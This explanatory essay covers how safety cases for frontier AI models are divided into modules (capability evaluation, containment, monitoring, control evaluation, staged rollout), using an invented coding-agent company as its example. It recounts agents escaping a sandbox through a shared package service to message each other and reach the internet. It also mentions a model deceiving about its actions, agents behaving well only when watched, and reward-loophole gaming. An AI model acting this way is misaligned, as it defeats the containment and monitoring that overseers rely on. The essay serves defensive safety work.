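# The modules of a safety case for a frontier AI model

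## What a safety case is and why it is built in parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and developers of self-driving cars write them, usually before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as building a plant. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been working out how to write them for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The developer explains why it thinks the risk of training or deploying the model is acceptable, a reviewer checks the reasoning, and a board or a regulator decides.

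*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's sketch, risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths reaches one in ten million. The arguments give reasons to think the system meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, expert opinion, reports from outside testers) supports those reasons. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. For an AI model, these are largely the operational context: who uses the system, for what, and with which tools, permissions and safeguards. A safety case for a chatbot without tools therefore does not cover the same model with access to a command line.

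The top claim of a safety case is the statement about acceptable risk that the whole case must support, and it has to concern outcomes. Evidence that a company followed a standard or tested with the best available methods may be useful, but Buhl and colleagues do not accept either as the top claim. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

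### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an engine maker has to support the claim that a bird strike on take-off will not bring down an aircraft. Its evidence is a rig test in which staff fired dead birds into a running engine and the casing held. Because the test covered only one engine and a few birds, the maker also needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The argument has to show that the test birds weighed at least as much as the birds around airports, that the engines leaving the factory match the one on the rig, and that the aircraft can climb away on its other engine if the damaged one stops. Each step is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence, so the case branches like a tree.

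Laying out the argument this way also lets a critic challenge a specific step. For example, a flock of geese can stop both engines, as one did to an airliner over New York in 2009, and then the step that relies on the other engine fails. This is a defeater, a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in the case. This particular defeater describes a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once.

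In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come to AI from safety engineering, argue that bird-strike tests are one step among many in making an aircraft safe. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a test flight that ends without a crash is a poor substitute for those decisions.

Two notations are common for drawing the tree. Goal Structuring Notation calls claims "goals", puts a "strategy" between a goal and the sub-goals beneath it, ends each branch in a "solution" (the evidence), and places context and assumptions at the side. Claims, Arguments, Evidence uses only the three kinds of node in its name. Both notations make a missing argument easier to spot, though they don't strengthen a weak one. Feakins and colleagues found a missing argument in a published framework for AI cyber risk, where the claim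 that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

### From British reactors to AI models

The formal safety case began in the British nuclear industry, in 1965 according to Feakins and colleagues. Before then, assurance mostly meant following design rules for the product. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because a builder who only has to satisfy the rules has little reason to look for hazards the rules missed. The energy and petrochemical industries, including offshore oil, adopted the safety case, as did transport. Defence, aerospace and software followed.

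Safety cases are less certain to work than their spread suggests. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective, although practitioners mostly think they are. Critics say that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

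The proposals for frontier AI date from 2024, when Buhl's group and another led by Joshua Clymer each published a framework, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, made safety cases a research agenda. AISI researchers have since written sketches and templates for particular arguments. Feakins and colleagues think that this work uses the name but omits much of the method. Their main complaint is that the AI versions mostly begin once a trained model exists and somebody wants to deploy it, whereas in the older industries the case starts with the design and lasts until decommissioning. By the time a model is trained, a developer can no longer easily choose a different training method, and the argument tends to be reduced to saying that tests found nothing wrong.

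### System cards and safety frameworks

Developers already publish two other kinds of document that a newcomer could mistake for a safety case. A system card (some companies say model card) is the developer's report on a released model. These reports have grown long. For Gemini 4 Argon, its frontier model of autumn 2026, Google issued a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The contents page of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists threat models, capability assessments, outside testing, monitoring and safeguards, which is most of the material a safety case would need. A safety case also needs an argument, which a report of this kind need not contain. Mowshowitz complained of scores and results "where I had no way to tell what they meant", whereas a safety case has to explain why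 a particular score, in a particular setting, makes the risk acceptable. The distinction is not sharp, though. Google's chapter on loss of control includes a section on key assumptions, which brings it closer to a safety case than a plain list of results would be.

A safety framework is a policy that covers all of a developer's frontier models and sets thresholds at which stronger protection becomes necessary. The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "critical capability levels". Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, explains these as the points where a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and a system at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys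 it.

A safety case is needed because of the word "sufficiently". A framework can hardly settle in advance what will suffice for a model nobody has built yet, so somebody has to argue it for each system. Buhl and colleagues also want the case to justify the framework itself. If the policy requires nothing extra below a certain threshold, the case must include an explanation of why a model just under it is safe enough to deploy in the way the developer has chosen.

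### Three kinds of argument

A hypothetical company has trained a frontier model and wants its 200 engineers to use it as a coding agent. The agent reads the company's code, runs commands and proposes changes. For example, it could help a disgruntled employee write malware, or it could insert a hidden flaw into the company's product.

The company might argue that the model is safe because it could not do such things even if it tried. This is called an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues saw it as the natural basis for safety cases about the systems of 2024, since the frameworks of the time already relied on it implicitly. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* applies it to scheming, a model's deceptive pursuit of aims its developer does not share. The argument rests on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or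 help someone do, something that causes severe harm. Their value depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model's best performance, because a model looks safer than it is when testers prompt it badly.

Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve. Mowshowitz notes that Google, in its summary for Argon, could not rule out several of its thresholds, and a developer that cannot rule out a capability cannot claim inability. Inability must also be argued separately for each harm. The invented company may be able to show that its model is no use to a bioweapons maker, but it will struggle to show that an agent good enough for 200 engineers is unable to write a subtle bug.

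For the bug, the company has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model. Three modules cover this argument: containment, monitor coverage and control evaluation. Containment means the technical limits on what a model can reach, change or communicate with. It usually includes a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment where the model's actions run. A monitor is a system, often another model, that inspects the agent's actions, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of harm. Monitor coverage is the share of relevant model activity that a working monitor inspects, and recall is the share of harmful events within that inspected activity that the monitor flags. Coverage and recall depend on the people who run the monitor, but monitorability, which is how reliably the model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour to a monitor, depends largely on the model. A control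 evaluation tests whether the safeguards together prevent harm if the model works against them.

The remaining argument is that the model would not try to cause harm. None of the five modules makes this argument by itself, and for now that seems right. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the training of a model towards intended behaviour, to prevent harm, and so relies heavily on sandboxing. Alignment can also get worse from one version to the next. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, according to a company interview quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A safety case may well include alignment results as extra support, but the safeguard modules have to hold up without them.

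### The five modules

A module is a part of a safety case with its own claim, evidence and assumptions. A safety case for a high-risk deployment usually has five modules.

| Module | What it must establish | Who supplies the evidence | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Which severe harms the model could cause, or help someone cause, at its best performance. | Specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, with evaluation engineers | A new model version, or better tools and prompting |
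| Containment | What the model can reach, change or communicate with, even when it tries to get out. | Security and infrastructure engineers | A new tool, permission or network route |
| Monitor coverage | How much of the relevant activity a working monitor sees, and how much of the harm in it the monitor flags. | The team that runs the monitors and logs | A gap in the logs, a new place of use, or a change in how the model reasons |
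| Control evaluation | That the safeguards together prevent harm when the model works against them. | A red team, meaning people or models assigned to attack the system and find its weaknesses | A change to any safeguard, or a more capable model |
| Staged rollout | That access widens only as evidence comes in, and that the company can narrow it again. | Release managers and whoever has the authority to refuse | An incident, or a wider group of users |

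Unlike the other modules, staged rollout limits how much harm a mistake in one of them can do. It works through gates, which are decision points where the company requires specified evidence before it widens access. In the example, the agent might go to ten volunteers before all 200 engineers (both figures are illustrative).

The table shows most of the reasons for dividing the case. Hardly anyone can judge both a virology test and a firewall configuration, so each part needs an author and a reviewer who know the subject. The parts also use different kinds of evidence: task scores for capability, a record of attempted escapes for containment, logs for coverage, and, for control, the rate at which a red team got something harmful past the defences. These can't sensibly be averaged. Finally, the parts become outdated at different times. If the company lets its agent download outside software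 packages, the containment module is immediately wrong and the control team has to rerun its attacks, but the virology results remain valid.

Dividing a safety case can obscure the links between its parts. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, sets out open questions for the field and proposes, among other things, a separate case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case is meant to give a view of the whole system, in which early decisions shape later ones, and that splitting it this way loses that view. They are objecting to a split by stage of development, but the worry also applies to a split by safeguard. The control evaluation relies on the capability evaluation's estimate of the model's skill, so if that estimate is wrong, both modules fail. A model that escapes its sandbox may also be able to reach the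 monitor's logs. Residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are counted, therefore has to be assessed for the whole case and can't be determined from five separate reports. The division is defensible as long as somebody is responsible for the top claim and looks for these links.

### Practice in late 2026

Since version 3.0 in September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework has required a safety case review both before external deployment and before a large internal rollout of models that reach certain critical capability levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The invented coding agent would fall under the internal rollout requirement of such a rule once it went to enough staff. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged that the April 2026 version improved the framework but still relied on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

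OpenAI began working seriously on safety cases after July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. This is quick procedural progress for seven weeks, but a company can adopt the procedure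 well before its safety cases reach the standard OpenAI called aspirational in September.

Anthropic and AISI have published more research than rules on safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic published several outlines, which it described as sketches of an argument's structure. It said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages and should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic, like Google DeepMind, has since included safety cases in its safety framework. AISI has mainly contributed the templates and the list of open problems. There is still no agreement on what a finished case must contain. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

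## Stating the claim and dividing it among the modules

Before writing the top claim of its safety case, a company has to describe where the agent will work, what could go wrong there and how much of that risk it will accept. "The agent is safe enough" means little without that description. The top claim is then easy to write, but dividing it among the modules without leaving gaps between them is harder.

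### The setting

The invented company starts by describing the operational context. Its 200 engineers will run the coding agent in 1,000,000 tool-using sessions a year (illustrative, like every number about this company), or about 20 sessions per engineer per working day. The description also names the model version, the tools, the code the agent can read and change, the accounts it acts under and the safeguards around it. Vague entries cause trouble later because different readings can require different containment modules. For example, "The agent can install packages" might mean packages from a list the security team has checked or from anywhere on the internet.

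Use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so release to 200 colleagues qualifies. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, models in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure, and OpenAI regards the step out of the research sandbox as a large change in risk. A company's other safety documents may not cover internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. It therefore seems not to cover an engineer who asks an obedient agent for malware.

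### The ways harm could come about

Safety engineers have fixed words for this step, which Feakins and colleagues take from an international standard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. AI researchers say "threat model" for roughly what engineers call a hazardous event. A first list for the coding agent might be:

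- An engineer uses the agent to write malware or copy customer data.
- The agent puts a hidden flaw into the company's product.
- The agent sends source code or passwords to a place where they should not go.
- The agent gets round a restriction in order to finish a task, and damages the company's systems or somebody else's on the way.
- The agent makes a plain mistake, such as deleting a database.

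The third and fourth entries match what OpenAI watches for most closely when its own staff use a new model, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

No list of risks is complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored access for some staff. Mowshowitz worries more generally about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists the risks and deals with each in turn. The invented company can add a line for harms that nobody thought of, though it can hardly test for them. Containment helps a little by limiting what any harm can reach, and staged rollout helps a little by reducing the number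 of sessions that run before somebody notices the harm.

It is also unclear how bad an event must be to go on the list. Feakins and colleagues note that the framework from Clymer's group counts only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who decides. For the coding agent, it seems better to list small hazards too. An agent that cheats on its own tests does the company very little harm this year, but the same habit could do serious harm once the agent has wider permissions.

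### The tolerable level and the top claim

Developers rarely put a number on tolerable risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is typical. It uses the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI's leadership decides what satisfies it, with advice from an internal group. A company can make decisions this way, but an outside reviewer has no standard to check them against.

The invented company chooses something it can count. A serious incident is any event that costs the company, its customers or an outsider more than $1 million to put right, and the company will accept fewer than one a year on average. It then assumes a harmful attempt in 1 session of 10,000, or 100 a year. An attempt here is any session in which the agent, on its own or at a user's request, takes steps that would lead to a serious incident if nothing stopped it. Blunders count as well as plots, since they cost the same. If *s* is the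 share of attempts that end in a serious incident, then

expected incidents a year = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × *s* = 100 × *s*

and the company needs *s* to be below 1%. Its safeguards together have to stop more than 99 attempts in 100.

A board can't infer from an average of fewer than one incident a year that any given year will probably have none. If incidents arrive independently at a rate of exactly one a year, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to about 5% requires a rate of 0.05 a year, which means that only 1 attempt in 2,000 may succeed.

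The limit also suits only harms of this size. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit for catastrophes is a yearly probability of one in ten million. If all 100 attempts aimed at a catastrophe, the safeguards could let through at most one attempt in a billion, and no test will show a rate that low. A developer would therefore much rather argue that the model cannot cause the worst harms, and keep safeguard arguments for harms where an occasional failure is tolerable. If the capability tests showed that the coding agent's model could cause a catastrophe, its safety case would need a second, far stricter claim.

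The top claim for ordinary harms then reads: "While up to 200 engineers use this version of the model as a coding agent, with the listed tools, permissions and safeguards, in no more than 1,000,000 sessions a year, its use causes fewer than one serious incident a year on average." The opening clause lists these conditions so that the company can tell when the claim no longer applies.

### Sub-claims and assumptions

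Each module now gets a sub-claim, and the module's author writes down what it needs from the other modules. The company does not set the shares for monitor coverage and recall until it has measured them.

| Module | Sub-claim for the coding agent | What it assumes of other modules |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | At its best performance, the agent is no more skilled at the listed harms than the recorded results show. | Containment: the agent has no tools in use that it lacked in the test. Staged rollout: nobody swaps the model version without a new test. |
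| Containment | The agent can reach only the listed code and services, even when it tries to get out. | Dangerous-capability evaluation: the agent is no better at breaking out than its results show. Monitor coverage: somebody notices failed escapes in time to close the hole. |
| Monitor coverage | A working monitor sees at least a stated share of tool-using sessions and flags at least a stated share of the harmful events in them. | Containment: the agent can't alter the logs or work outside the logged tools. Dangerous-capability evaluation: the agent is no better at hiding its intentions than its results show. |
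| Control evaluation | With every safeguard on, fewer than 1 harmful attempt in 100 ends in a serious incident. | Dangerous-capability evaluation: the red team attacks at least as well as the agent could. Containment and monitor coverage: the safeguards in the test match those in use. |
| Staged rollout | Access widens only when the evidence for each gate is in, and the company can withdraw the agent quickly. | Monitor coverage: incidents in a small group show up in the logs. Control evaluation: the result still holds for a larger group. |

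The sub-claim of the control evaluation is the 1% figure the company needs, but the evaluation is a test in which a red team stands in for the agent. Its result carries over to real use only if the assumptions in the last column hold. The other modules exist largely to support those assumptions.

The last column also shows that three modules rely on the capability evaluation, and that containment and monitor coverage rely on each other.

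A sub-claim can be true as written and still provide no protection. According to 日本時事新聞, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents wrote files into an internal service for software packages, used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate, and reached the internet through it. Every agent had permission to use that service. The containment author in the example therefore has to add that no service on the list can be used to reach anything off the list.

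No module in the table supports the assumption that harmful attempts occur in 1 session of 10,000. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, a 1% success rate would mean ten serious incidents a year, even if every sub-claim in the table is true.

### How OpenAI divides the matter

Other divisions put that missing number in a different place. In August 2026, after the break-in, OpenAI grouped its safeguards under monitoring, alignment and security measures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The guidelines it published on 28 September kept this grouping in their technical part, as alignment, containment and monitoring, and added two parts, one on operations and one on incident investigation.

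The alignment part covers how OpenAI trains a model and how it measures the result. Agents and people review the training tasks for loopholes, because a model that earns reward through a loophole learns to look for more of them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also wants developers to track whether a model can tell that it is in a test, with thresholds that block further work. OpenAI wants them to keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. Mowshowitz's outline adds backtesting and worst-case stress tests. For containment, developers should harden the sandboxes and the systems that host them, and use versions of the model still in training to attack both. The monitoring part calls for a live system with high recall. According to 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training run pauses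 automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

The operational part sets out who is accountable. It includes a written dissent and a veto for senior leaders, makes responsibility for safety part of those leaders' performance reviews, and requires a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case. After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause by removing parts of the training or resampling it, and OpenAI publishes their findings.

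This scheme has no separate parts for dangerous-capability evaluation, control evaluation or staged rollout. This is partly because the guidelines leave out deployment, and a training run has no users to admit in stages. Other headings cover some of control evaluation, through the attacks on the sandbox and the stress tests. But nothing in the scheme corresponds to the sub-claim that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 gets through all the safeguards at once. A developer who tested each safeguard separately could follow the three technical headings without learning whether that sub-claim is true.

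On the other hand, the operational part covers who has the authority and duty to act, which the five modules handle badly. In the table above, only staged rollout mentions people with authority, and it deals with widening access. If nobody is obliged to answer an alert, that is a weakness in the company, and a test of the monitor won't find it.

OpenAI has since tied these documents to its computing systems. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. These jobs include training experiments, evaluations and data processing. Because the jobs vary so much, staff must either write many safety cases or use one case for many jobs. If jobs share a case, somebody has to check that each one meets the case's conditions.

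The post that OpenAI published on 18 November has four layers: alignment, security and sandboxing, blocking safeguards, and monitoring with response. Blocking safeguards, the new layer, are systems that judge a user's request or a model's action and stop the dangerous ones. In the five-module scheme, their detection falls under monitor coverage, and the control evaluation tests whether the blocking works. OpenAI can list blocking separately because it is describing safeguards. Capability and control evaluations are not among the layers because they don't protect anyone by themselves, but a safety case needs both to show that the layers are good enough. A company that turned the four layers directly into four modules would have to put that evidence elsewhere.

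### Where alignment evidence belongs

Alignment comes first in OpenAI's September and November lists but is absent from the five modules. Its inclusion depends on whether the developer wants to lower its estimate of risk based on how the model behaves.

The control-evaluation sub-claim doesn't depend on the agent's alignment, but the top claim does. The sub-claim concerns what happens once an attempt is under way, so it holds whether the agent makes 100 attempts a year or 10,000. For the top claim to hold if the agent tried something harmful in every session, the safeguards would have to stop all but one of a million attempts, which nobody could demonstrate. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore depends partly on the agent's alignment and partly on the honesty of 200 engineers. Alignment is an assumption of the case until the company offers evidence for that figure, at which point alignment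 becomes a sixth module, even if the company doesn't call it one.

Part of the evidence is easy to collect. If reviewers check 30,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no harmful attempt, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000, because at that rate a clean sample would occur only about 5% of the time. The engineers produce that many sessions in 11 days. The estimate assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful attempt in the sample and that the agent will behave the same way in future. These assumptions may be roughly right for blunders and dishonest engineers. A clean sample is much weaker evidence about an agent that behaves well while it suspects that somebody is watching and waits for a better moment.

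The assessment that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, has begun at OpenAI shows what a fuller module might contain. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will examine: that training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developers, that strong tests and red-teaming don't bring subversion out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim is weak support without the fourth, because the monitor may have missed any attempts. An alignment module would therefore depend on monitor coverage, and the teams working on alignment and monitoring could not work in isolation.

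How far a safety case can rely on the alignment module depends on the model's stage. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, models in development may not have finished their alignment training. Alignment evidence is still worth collecting at that stage because the developer can use it to detect when a run is going wrong. OpenAI relies more on alignment as a model moves towards release, partly because the model is no longer confined to the sandbox.

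Anthropic's policy once required a separate case for alignment. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes it as requiring an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. A separate case gives alignment proper attention, but someone then has to make sure that the two cases use the same attempt rate.

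For the coding agent, it is probably most honest to keep 1 in 10,000 as a stated assumption of the top claim. The clean sample would be cited as support for the part about blunders and dishonest users, with an open statement that nobody has shown the figure holds for a scheming agent.

### What safety engineers would change

Besides the place of alignment, Feakins and colleagues would object to leaving out the methods that other dangerous industries use in their safety cases. Both founding papers, by Buhl's group and by Clymer's, recommend safety cases because those industries use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that if AI developers leave out the methods, the recommendation loses its basis and developers should call the result something else. The argument is sound if the older methods worked, but the evidence that they did is limited.

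They miss the methods of risk management. An engineer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces the likelihood or severity of what remains, and records each action in a hazard log. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner may stop only when the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

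For the coding agent, this would mean asking, before anybody designs a monitor, whether the agent needs passwords at all. If it can work without them, withholding them removes the hazard of leaked passwords, and no safeguard is needed against it. Even if the company had already met the top claim of fewer than one serious incident a year, it would still have to do a week of engineering work if that would halve the expected number of incidents.

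They would also draw the tree differently. In their worked example, the top goal is that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events come beneath it, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims) and help with weapons of mass destruction. Each event has beneath it the controls that apply during development, at deployment and afterwards. Drawn this way, the coding agent's case would branch first into the five ways harm could come about, and the modules would supply evidence further down.

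Containment limits what the agent can reach, but it does almost nothing to stop an engineer from asking for malware and taking it home on a laptop. The company's only safeguards against that hazard are the monitor and the agent's refusals. A reviewer who goes through the case module by module could easily miss this weakness. The simplest remedy is to keep the modules, since they match the teams that produce the evidence, and add a hazard log that shows which modules bear on each hazard and who is responsible for the remaining risk.

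Two of their points are less convincing. They note that even a tiny chance of human extinction makes the risk infinite, and respond by requiring only that risk be reduced as far as "reasonably practicable". But if the loss is infinite, no measure to reduce it is ever disproportionate, so the principle would forbid deployment altogether. It works well enough when losses are finite, as with incidents that cost $1 million. Their complaint that frontier safety cases begin only after training is also weaker since OpenAI's September guidelines, which require the documentation before a reinforcement-learning run continues, although there is still no single case that covers a system's whole life.

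### Building from templates

A second proposal keeps the claim-and-evidence tree and tries to make its parts reusable. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted what they found into types of claim, argument and evidence. A sub-claim may belong to more than one type. Templates specify how to assemble these parts, and "patterns" combine templates to handle recurring problems, such as a system that keeps changing or one with no agreed right answer to test against.

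The practical benefit lies in the blanks that an author has to fill in. In the published cases Lee and colleagues looked for claims without conditions, comparisons without a threshold, and test results without any standard of quality. They built their templates to close such gaps, and added update triggers, which are events that oblige the author to reopen a claim. "The agent can't get out of its sandbox" would not pass. The containment author would have to write something like: "With this model version and the tool list of 1 March, the agent can't open a connection to any address outside the approved list. Evidence: 500 escape attempts by a red team with full knowledge of the network. Reopen if anybody adds a tool, a permission or a route." (The date and the 500 are illustrative.)

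Lee and colleagues also allow comparative claims that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The invented company might claim that the agent causes serious incidents no more often than its engineers did without it. If the company has kept good records, this could be easier to support than an absolute number. But it would cover only the kinds of harm that engineers already cause, and there is no human baseline for one faulty model making the same mistake in thousands of sessions at once. The absolute claim is the safer choice here, with the comparison as background.

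Their method would matter even more to a company that buys its model. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier can change the model without notice. The version in use would then differ from the version that was tested. The invented company doesn't have this problem because it trained its own model.

The two proposals conflict over justification by behaviour. Lee and colleagues see AI safety cases moving towards it and away from justification by design, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Feakins and colleagues regard reliance on behaviour as the main fault of existing cases. For the coding agent, each is right about a different part of the system. Engineers design the network, the permissions and the logs, so they can justify them by their design, much as they would a reactor's cooling system. But nobody designed the model's skill at getting round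 them, so the company can learn about that only by testing.

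## Dangerous-capability evaluation

If evaluations show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the safety case can set aside the harms that depend on it. Otherwise, this module has to state how strong the capability is, so that the people who build the sandbox and the monitor know what to design against. Developers still argue that the best models of late 2026 are unable to cause some biological harms, but that argument no longer holds for cybersecurity.

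### From risk model to test result

The most detailed inability argument concerns cyberattacks. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and work down to a test score. They don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet connect a test score to a numerical risk.

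The developer first separates novel attacks from conventional ones. Since nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, the developer promises to watch for them after release and to take the model offline if necessary. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of a threat actor, a method and a target. In the template's running example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests the easiest risk models first, reasoning that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

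Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they need a proxy task that is safe to run and on which success correlates with success at the real task. The template has two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the model has to recover a hidden string from a target system, which makes scoring easy because testers only need to check whether the model recovered the string.

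Goemans and colleagues rank the "cybersecurity apprentice" one level above the non-expert. The threshold is the apprentice's score without the model. If a non-expert with the model's help matches that score, the model has raised them a level and the claim fails. To set the threshold, the developer has to measure how real apprentices score on the same challenges with only an internet search, or ask experts to estimate it.

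The testers then run the model alone, with an overseer who gives hints, or as an assistant to human volunteers. The developer reports that the score stayed below the threshold in each arrangement and adds evidence that the testers got the model's best performance.

Each step replaces a claim with one that is easier to test, but the new claim can be true when the original is false. Goemans and colleagues list defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail. States keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly. A well-funded attacker may have better training data than the testers. The remedies Goemans and colleagues usually propose are outside validation and a cautious threshold.

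The rule of testing the easiest risk models first seems less reliable now than it did in 2024. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware and grades its challenges by difficulty. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. A model with such results can fail an easy test and still be dangerous at something harder. A model can also fail a proxy task for an irrelevant reason. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure didn't show much about its skill with industrial equipment.

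The template also focuses on the wrong threat actor for the invented company's coding agent. Goemans and colleagues were considering people who misuse a model, and they described attacks initiated by an AI system as speculative. On the company's list of harms, only the engineer who wants malware is such a person. In the other four entries the agent itself causes the harm, so the evaluation has to measure whether the agent can cause it, rather than how much the agent improves a person's abilities.

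### Why inability fails in cyber

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cyber capability, the higher of two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model meets the lower threshold, High, if it can either develop working zero-day remote exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about) against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

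Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the given flaw and broke in using a different published flaw that it remembered. Because the test partly measured memory, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser without suggesting any approaches. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release.

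Irregular also tested Astra before release and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two evaluations used different targets and different levels of effort, since OpenAI let Astra run at its highest reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents. A developer with only Irregular's result could have argued in good faith that Astra fell short of at least part of the Critical threshold.

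*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved on from capture-the-flag challenges because they were too simple and unrealistic and hardly represented defensive monitoring. AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must chain many steps together, starting from initial access to the network. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a later checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish any range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and it completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

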